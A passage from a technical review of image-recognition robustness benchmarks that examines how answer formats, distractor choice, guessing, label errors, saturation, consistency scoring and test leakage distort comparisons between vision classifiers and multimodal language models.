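These effects explain much of a disagreement that Kisel and colleagues describe in their supplement. Yuhui Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why are visually-grounded language models bad at image classification?*, found that multimodal language models did far worse than CLIP on ImageNet. The models they tested accepted only short prompts, so each prompt listed only 100 classes, and answers outside the list counted as wrong. When the models described images freely, the scorer checked whether the text contained the class name, which rejects synonyms and more specific names.

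Huan Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting MLLMs* that newer models approach or surpass CLIP-like systems. Their tests were mostly multiple choice, with at most 26 options because each was labeled with a letter. Distractors with similar names lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by only 2.3 points, and the team concluded that harder options matter little. Kisel and colleagues used the same kind of distractor and measured losses of 4 to 11 points on the four models they tested.

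The two papers tested different models, so part of their disagreement may be real. But the test format alone could have produced both conclusions. On the 625 photographs, GPT-4o looks better or worse than SigLIP 2 depending on which paper's method one uses. In the ImageNet re-annotations, correcting the labels also helped the language models more than the classifiers.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may lose less accuracy as the list grows. But the rank formula applies to them too, so a score near 100% with random distractors would be weak evidence of how well they classify.

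### The two-option scores on ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues used an even shorter list for ImageNet-D. They asked each language model to identify the main object in the picture by choosing between the true class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 had given its highest confidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column estimates how often each model chose correctly without guessing, assuming that any guesses were random.

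| Model (language component) | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | ImageNet-D, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 13B) | 88.77 | 71.96 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA (Vicuna 13B) | 79.32 | 49.65 | about 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna 13B) | 89.08 | 71.95 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna 13B) | 86.83 | 72.90 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Hermes-Yi-34B) | 85.83 | 64.76 | 29.5 |

The correction follows from a simple model. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among n options on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k) / n, so

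k = (ns − 1) / (n − 1)

and with two options k = 2s − 1. Every drop in the table therefore doubles after correction. MiniGPT-4 loses 16.8 points between the two tests as published and about 34 after correction.

CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D when choosing among at least 113 classes, where guessing gets less than 1%. MiniGPT-4 scored 71.96%, but it chose between only two objects, so its higher score doesn't show that it recognises these pictures better than CLIP. Correcting for guessing lowers its score to 43.9%, which still isn't comparable with CLIP's because telling a plunger from one other object is easier than picking it out of a hundred.

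CLIP ViT-B/16's two-option score is missing, though it needs only two similarities that CLIP had already computed. It must be at least 21.9%, since a class that scores higher than all the others also scores higher than the one distractor. CLIP ViT-L/14, which was one of the surrogates, would also score exactly 0% in this format.

The distractor also makes the comparison with ImageNet unfair. On ImageNet-D, it is always a class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked above the correct one, whereas CLIP classifies about three quarters of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and for those the distractor ranked below the correct class. Some of each model's drop in accuracy may therefore come from a more plausible wrong option rather than a harder image.

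LLaVA seems to have favored the wrong option. It scored 40.5% on the texture pictures and 36.3% on the material pictures, too far below 50% for chance to explain. It may have inherited CLIP's bias toward the wrong option through its CLIP image encoder, but that can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder and scored about 67% on both.

Two other features of the design make it hard to treat the scores as a measure of vision alone. The printed prompt always puts the true class first, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention shuffling the order, so any preference for the first option would raise a model's score. The two LLaVA-NeXT models also have different language components, and their scores are eight points apart.

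### OOD-CV photographs and sketches as questions

Another way to test a language model is to turn a labelled picture into a question. *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) does this with photographs from OOD-CV, the benchmark of unusual poses, textures, weather and other factors. The resulting test, OODCV-VQA, has 1,400 questions of the form "Is there a/an {} in the image?" and 2,844 about how many objects of a given kind the picture shows. Of the 20 open models tested, 16 got at least 95% of the yes/no questions right. Tu and colleagues conclude that such models excel at understanding out-of-distribution pictures.

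The yes/no scores can't support that conclusion, because the correct answer to all 1,400 questions is "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% without using the pictures. PandaGPT did score 100%, but its accuracy fell to 2.1% on a second version of the questions, which adds a condition, such as the object's removal from the scene, that makes every correct answer "no". Another model, Fuyu, fell from 98.4% to 2.0%. PandaGPT's drop suggests that it was answering "yes" without using the pictures, and Tu and colleagues also suspect that both models answer "yes" by default.

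A good score on both versions isn't evidence that the model used the image either. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 95.8% and 98.6%, but answering whether a removed object would still be there doesn't require the image.

The counting questions are more informative. The answer is 0 for 31.6% of them, so a model could get that score by always answering "0". Eight of the 20 models did little or no better, scoring between 30% and 35%. Qwen-VL-Chat scored highest, at 65.6%, which requires using the images. Tu and colleagues report that every model scored at least five points lower on counting here than on VQAv2, an ordinary set of questions about pictures. This fits poorly with the claim that the models excel.

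GPT-4V got 71.2% of the counts right, but its score isn't comparable with the other 20 because it was tested on a different sample. Tu and colleagues gave it about 100 questions per dataset, using only ones that four versions of another model, InstructBLIP, had all answered wrongly. This is similar to how ImageNet-D selects for shared failures.

Their second set, Sketchy-VQA, uses line drawings. It covers the 50 object names that are most frequent in ordinary language, with 40 sketches per name and two yes/no questions per sketch, for a total of 4,000 questions. A harder version uses the 50 least frequent names. Both old and new models struggled with the sketches, though models with stronger language components generally did better. Tu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how little information a sketch contains. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation, since web collections contain plenty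 of drawings. The harder version may test vocabulary as much as vision, because its object names are rarer.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) scored CLIP and SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A by zero-shot classification, then had GPT-4o write question-answer pairs about the same pictures. The two sets of scores come from different systems, however. For the questions, they connected CLIP to a separate question-answering network and replaced SigLIP 2 with PaliGemma 2, which contains a SigLIP encoder. They also tested BLIP-2, a multimodal language model, on the questions but not on zero-shot classification. The BLIP-2 variants built on the language model FLAN-T5 held up better than those built on OPT, another sign that a question-answering score reflects the whole system and not just its image encoder.

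### Damaged pictures under unchanged questions

Researchers can alter the pictures in an existing benchmark instead of writing new questions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 kinds of change, 42 of them at three strengths and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. It uses samples from two multiple-choice benchmarks: 869 questions from MMBench, which covers perception and reasoning, and 532 ten-option questions from MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects. Its main comparison includes nine open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

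They also ran every model without the pictures, a control that most tests of this kind lack. The visual gain (VG) is the accuracy that the picture adds:

VG = accuracy with the picture − accuracy without it

The visual gain, which is a model's accuracy with the pictures minus its accuracy without them, averages 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, gets 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with the pictures and 24.4% without them, so damaging the pictures can't lower its accuracy much. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the visual gain. The strongest upsampling, which resamples the picture, removed 66% of the visual gain on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro. The next table gives the average drop in points for some other changes.

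| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, weakest setting | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Lower brightness, strongest setting | 1.6 | – |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |

How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much it lowers these models' accuracy. A faint glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench five times as much as severe darkening did, and more than a stronger glass blur did. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is the image encoders, which cut a picture into patches and may depend on the fine structure inside each one. They didn't test the encoders separately, so the cause could also be how the language component uses the encoders' output.

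Three of the changes in the table can alter the correct answer to a question. A mirrored bus is still a bus, but mirroring changes the answer to a question about what stands to its left. Inverted colours and greyscale do the same to questions about colour. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, so some of the losses on these rows may come from correct readings of the altered picture. Blur and darkening don't have this problem, at least while the picture stays readable.

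*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers conditions that a robot might meet, such as transparent objects, odd camera angles, glare and clutter. Its roughly 7,200 examples include existing pictures, new photographs and edited images. The most useful part here is a subset that has the same questions for each picture before and after editing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, by model family.

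| Model family | Before editing | After editing | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 | 15.5 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The editing barely lowers the scores of InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 because they got so little right beforehand. A drop in score is informative only when the starting score is well above what a model could get without seeing the picture.

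Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the best overall score on the full benchmark, 58.1%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 at 44.8%. The overall score combines multiple-choice questions with tasks in which the model must point to an object or draw a box around it. GPT-5.5 scores highest of the 16 models on the multiple-choice questions about spatial relations (80.3%) but gets only 30.5% when it has to locate a target object. Its overall rank therefore depends on the mix of answer formats as well as on how well it handles glare and clutter. Wu and colleagues also limited every reply to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may lower the scores of models that reason at length before answering.

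### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

When a researcher compares a classifier with a language model, the difference in their scores reflects recognition only if the following are the same for both:

1. The pictures, the accepted labels and the rule for photographs that show several classes.
2. The options. Either the language model chooses from the classifier's full list, or the classifier chooses from the language model's short one.
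3. The class names, because "crane" and "construction crane" are different questions.
4. The independence of the distractors. If they come from the mistakes of one competitor or its close relative, that competitor starts at a disadvantage.
5. The information in each request. A classifier judges each photograph separately, so a language model shouldn't see ten from the same class together.

The second condition is easy to meet with a classifier, which can handle any short list of labels if the scorer ignores its other outputs. Ollikka and colleagues did this when they gave vision networks and language models the same two labels for each rotated object. With a language model, the researcher can compute the probability the model assigns to each class name as an answer and choose the most probable one. Yuhui Zhang and colleagues proposed this method, which rules out off-list answers, but with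 1,000 classes it takes about 1,000 times as long as letting the model write one answer. LAION-C avoids this problem because its 16 broad classes fit easily into any prompt.

Researchers should set the scoring rule for off-list answers in advance, including the text encoder, which they should choose using photographs outside the test. Since some models do better with the list and others without it, a careful study would report both the repaired closed-world score and the open-world score. It would also report the scores from guessing, from always giving the most common answer, and from running the same language model without the pictures. Always giving the most common answer scores 100% on OODCV-VQA's yes/no questions.

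## How quickly the new tests are solved

The tests that replaced ImageNet-A also started with low scores, but a release paper only covers the models of that year. Signs of saturation that anyone can measure help show whether later models have solved a test.

### Signs of saturation

Three measurements help to detect a saturated test:

- the distance between the best score and the score ceiling set by the labels
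- the spread of scores among strong models, compared with the differences that chance would produce
- the number of months since release, since a low top score means more after three years of new models than after three months

Scores on a saturated test can stall far below 100%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 photographs have a wrong label, so the ceiling is 70%. Four strong models score 66%, 67%, 67% and 68%, and no new model does better over the next three years. The best score is 32 points below 100% but only two points below the ceiling.

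The spread in this example is also too small to mean much. Two models' scores on the same photographs differ only because of the photographs that exactly one of them gets right. If one model alone is right on u photographs and the other alone on w, then

difference = (u − w) / n, with a standard error of about √(u + w) / n

where n is the number of photographs. If u = 55 and w = 45, the difference is one point and so is its standard error, so the test can't tell which model is better.

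If instead nearly all the labels are right and the ceiling is 97%, the same four scores mean that progress has stalled before the test is saturated, since the best model still makes real errors on about 29% of the photographs. Only an audit of the labels can distinguish the two cases.

The ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard falls between these two cases. In Guo's audit, the best score came within six points of the implied ceiling, but even with corrected labels the same model was wrong on about a third of the pictures that show an ImageNet class. Researchers can still use the pictures to find model errors, but the original labels leave little room to measure further progress.

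Some parts of a test can also saturate before others. LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths, and Li and colleagues report one ViT-H's scores at each strength. On Luminance Checkerboard, it scored 99.7% at the mildest level and 56.6% at the strongest. On Glitched, it scored 95.9% and 47.1% at the same two levels. The mild levels of these two distortions left almost no room for improvement at release, so later progress has to come from the strong ones.

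### Scores since release

The table gives the percentage accuracy of a leading model from each release paper and, where known, a later result. The later scores come from Rubinstein and colleagues for ImageNet-D and CounterAnimal, Guo for ImageNet-Hard, *NOVUM* for OOD-CV and Leinberger for PUG.

| Test (release) | Score at release | Later score | Later model (year) | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
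| ImageNet-D, backgrounds (March 2024) | 21.5 (CLIP ResNet-101) | 59.4; 78.5 with masks | SigLIP (2025) | Zero-shot, full class list |
| ImageNet-Hard (2023) | 39.0 (EfficientNet-L2) | 62.5, ImageNet half only | Best of 103 classifiers (2026) | 1,000 classes |
| OOD-CV (2021) | 69.8 (ResNet-50, 2023 version) | 85.2 | NOVUM (2023) | 10 classes |
| ImageNet-V (2022) | 49.9 (vision transformer) | – | – | ImageNet classes |
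| PUG: ImageNet (2023) | 42.4 (Swin, mean of ten factors) | 56.6 | DINOv3-L (2026) | ImageNet classes |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon group (2024) | 81.5 (ConvNeXt-L) | 70.5 | AlphaCLIP with masks (2025) | 1,000 classes |
| LAION-C (June 2025) | 67.5 (EVA-G) | – | – | 16 broad classes |

Scores rose fastest on ImageNet-D. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that wasn't used in the filtering, seems to have reached 59.4% on the background pictures about 13 months after the benchmark's release. Rubinstein and colleagues' 78.5% isn't a fair score, because they used the correct label to choose which object to cut out of each picture.

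Part of the rise to 59.4% may come from a change in scoring, because CLIP ViT-L/14, a surrogate that should get 0%, got 17.6% in the same study. A difference in class names, prompts or preprocessing apparently raised its score.

The other rows have similar problems. The two ImageNet-Hard scores cover different sets of images. NOVUM is a specialized model that learned ten classes as three-dimensional shapes, so its 85.2% on OOD-CV is little evidence of how well models trained on the web would do. The CounterAnimal score went down because later papers have mostly rerun older CLIP models, so it doesn't show how good the best current model is. PUG has held up best among the sets with a recent result, but it has no human scores, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

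The ImageNet-V team replaced it with the larger ImageNet-V+ within a year. No one seems to have published a newer model's plain accuracy on LAION-C in the 18 months since its release, or on ImageNet-D in 2026.

A test set with no scores from recent models is untested, which doesn't mean it is unsolved. Its release score is a lower bound on what the best model can do today, and the bound gets weaker with every new model that nobody tests. On ImageNet-A, most of the rise in scores came with a single new kind of model, so a year or two without scores can hide a large change. Given DINOv3-L's result on PUG, it would also be wrong to assume that newer models have solved the set.

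Researchers have a reason to keep using the old sets, because every earlier model already has a score on them. In their April 2026 audit of 22 vision-language models, Jia and colleagues used ImageNet-A, rather than one of its successors, to test hard natural photographs. It still revealed a weakness, as CLIP models with extra training to resist tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes scored only 34.2%, lower than ordinary CLIP.

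### Why some tests fall faster

ImageNet-D was probably solved so quickly mostly because its images were filtered against one family of models. Three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, and a model trained differently avoids many of CLIP's mistakes. When Rubinstein and colleagues scored SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 in the same way, SigLIP scored about 40 points higher.

*OODBench* may have the same problem. GPT-4o scores 93.1% on its ordinary pictures but 58.3% and 41.7% on its two out-of-distribution groups. Gemini scores 87.7%, 51.6% and 35.2% on the same three sets. The published statistics fit yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so a model that couldn't see the pictures would score about 50%. Unfamiliar pictures alone can lower a score to 50% but not below it. Scores of 42% and 35% suggest that the hardest pictures were chosen because they mislead models much like these,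 so a model that makes different mistakes could quickly score much higher.

Having few answer options brings scores closer together, because guessing helps weak models more than strong ones. With two options, guessing halves the gap between two models' scores, while with 16 it shrinks the gap by only 6%. At release, LLaVA-1.5 got 73.3% on ImageNet-D's background pictures by choosing between two classes, so the test in that format left much less room for improvement. LAION-C has 16 options, but its classes are so broad that a model can't lose points for confusing two breeds of dog. Li and colleagues' prompt also helped GPT-4o and Gemini by giving examples of what belongs in each class and telling them to guess when unsure.

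Higher input resolution helps only on some tests. When ImageNet-Hard was released, the top-scoring models took the largest inputs, though two networks that differed only in resolution scored the same. On LAION-C, the top two models, both EVA, take inputs of 560 and 448 pixels, but a ViT-L at 224 pixels (57.8%) scores about the same as a larger ViT-H at 336 pixels (57.3%). Higher resolution can make a small object clearer, but it can't restore detail that a mosaic has replaced.

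Training on the test's own kind of picture raises scores much faster. A ResNet-18 tripled its ImageNet-D score after training on easy generated pictures, and Li and colleagues raised a ViT-H's average score on LAION-C from 57.3% to 87.7% by training it on the benchmark's distortions. That is 20 points above EVA-G, so models had plenty of room to improve on LAION-C at release. Anyone with the public code could also raise a model's score this way without learning much about robustness. Generated pictures are now common on the web, so new encoders presumably train on them whether or not their developers intend it.

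Test images can also leak into training data. ImageNet-Hard is the most exposed of the seven sets because it reuses pictures from public test sets that had been online for years. The effect on encoders is probably modest. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted more than eight million training images resembling ImageNet-Sketch drawings, CLIP's score on that test fell by about five points. The risk is greater for multimodal language models, which could memorise a question together with its answer.

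### Repeated tries and close variants

In November 2026, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that are easy for people but hard for vision models. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

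The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. To qualify, a seed had to test a single ability, be easy to explain and solve, and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

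This filter is much looser than ImageNet-D's, which kept a picture only if all four surrogates failed. If each of the five models gets a question right 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, so nearly half of such questions would still qualify.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in two opposite ways. The lenient score, pass@k, asks whether a model is right at least once in k tries, and the strict score, passᵏ, asks whether it is right every time. If a model is right on each try with probability p, independently of the other tries, then

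pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and passᵏ = pᵏ

| Accuracy on one try | Right at least once in 4 | Right on all 4 | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |

The two models are seven points apart on a single try, indistinguishable under the lenient score and 23 points apart when they must answer four close variants correctly. Using close variants separates the models without making the pictures harder. It also adds a check on luck and memorisation, because a model that has memorised one answer still has to solve the other three.

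The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try, and all five reached 100% on the lenient family score. On the strict family score, which requires consistent success across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the lenient score exceeded the strict one by 7.6 to 80.1 points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

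Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest kinds were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image. If perception errors occur only on those, a question with an image produced about twice as many errors as one without. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less on perception than on text and symbols. Similarly, in *OODBench*, GPT-4o's score on the easier of the two out-of-distribution groups fell from 58.3% to 51.9% when it reasoned step by step.

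Scoring each ability separately, like repeating tries, can reveal perception errors in current models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of basic visual abilities, reports counting accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5%, even among models whose overall accuracy is much higher. An average over many abilities can get close to its maximum while one of them barely improves.

### What consistency scoring measures

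Models' errors on repeated tries aren't independent, which limits how much those tries can lower a score. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests multimodal agents on how land has changed over four decades of satellite pictures and counts how often each model reached the right conclusion in three passes over 226 questions. The table gives percentages calculated from those counts. The last column is the cube of the average, which is the result independent errors would give.

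| Model | Right at least once | Average of single passes | Right all three times | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 85.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.9 | 88.6 | 84.1 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 89.8 | 80.7 | 68.1 | 52.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.9 | 62.1 | 41.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.8 | 40.4 | 18.6 | 6.6 |

Strict scoring counts a question as solved only if the model succeeds in all three passes. Every model scored higher on this measure than it would have if its errors were independent across passes, so each tends to fail on the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 20 questions in all three passes and was inconsistent on only 13. Strict scoring therefore lowered its score by just over three points, compared with almost 22 for GPT-6 Luna. Strict scoring restores the spread between models mainly by lowering the scores of those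 that are right by luck. GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek Flash are three points apart if one success is enough and 16 points apart under strict scoring.

When scoring required three correct passes instead of one, the six leading models lost 6.8 points on mapping questions but only 2.4 on questions they could answer by computing from recorded variables.

The size of a gap made this way depends on how many correct answers in a row the test requires. With enough required, any model that sometimes errs will score close to zero, just as ImageNet-D's scores fell with each added surrogate. A person who miscounts once in 30 tries would get four in a row right only 87% of the time, so a strict score of 92% isn't evidence that a model is less reliable than a person. A strict score is useful mainly to someone who plans to run a model unsupervised and needs to know how often it will fail at least once.

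Wrong answer keys also do more damage under a strict score. If 2% of questions have a wrong key, scattered at random, about 8% of families of four contain at least one, and a perfect model would fail all of those families. The error rate can be much higher for expert questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or not physical. At that rate, about half of all families of four would be impossible to pass. Simple tests have an advantage here because questions about mugs and neon signs are far easier to check.

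Most image encoders, including CLIP, give the same answer to the same picture every time, so testing their consistency requires variants of the picture. Taesiri and colleagues' zoom study uses a lenient form of this scoring, in which a network gets credit if it labels any one of 324 crops correctly. A strict form would require the correct label in every crop that still shows the object. LAION-C and ImageNet-ES would also suit this kind of scoring, since both contain many versions of each photograph.

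### Renewing or hiding the test

Hiding the questions is the simplest defence against leaks. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private, and the evaluation runs without internet access. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors. Guo needed ImageNet-Hard's public pictures and labels to show that about a third of the labels in its ImageNet half are wrong. A hidden test also becomes less secret over time, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its maker's servers. The host may be testing its own models too, as Google does here, although they didn't come first.

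Another option is to generate new pictures for each round. Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to do this for ten kinds of animal:

1. Write 20 prompts per animal, with details such as fog, clothing or an odd posture.
2. Have Z-Image, an open image generator, draw pictures from each prompt.
3. Score each prompt on the share of its pictures that a target classifier gets wrong, and on how closely CLIP matches the pictures to a plain phrase such as "a photo of a cat".
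4. Recombine and mutate the best prompts, and repeat for eight generations.

CLIP scored 38.3% on the resulting pictures, and SigLIP 2 did better. The procedure can make a new edition whenever the old one leaks, but it relies on CLIP, one of the models being tested, to confirm that a picture still shows the right animal. If CLIP can't recognise a clear picture of a cat, it rates the picture a poor match, so the search tends to discard the failures that a test of CLIP should find. Having people check every edition would fix this, but generated tests were meant to avoid that expense.

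Tests built from distortions are easier to renew because a program can apply the distortions to any photograph. *Back to Source* did this with LAION-C's six distortions, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures as material for the mosaics and stickers. But the distortions stay the same, so a model can learn them from other photographs. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-H gained about 30 points without training on any of the test photographs. *Back to Source* also fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce its pictures exactly, which would also let anyone generate them for training.

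Google has asked the public to help renew the exam by submitting everyday questions that current models get wrong. Submissions are open until December 15, 2026, and winners will share $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, which hosts the contest. Their questions may go into later versions of the exam. Choosing questions that current models miss keeps the test hard, so a low score on the next version won't show that models have stopped improving. Keeping some old questions in every version would make the scores comparable, but those questions would have had the most time to leak.
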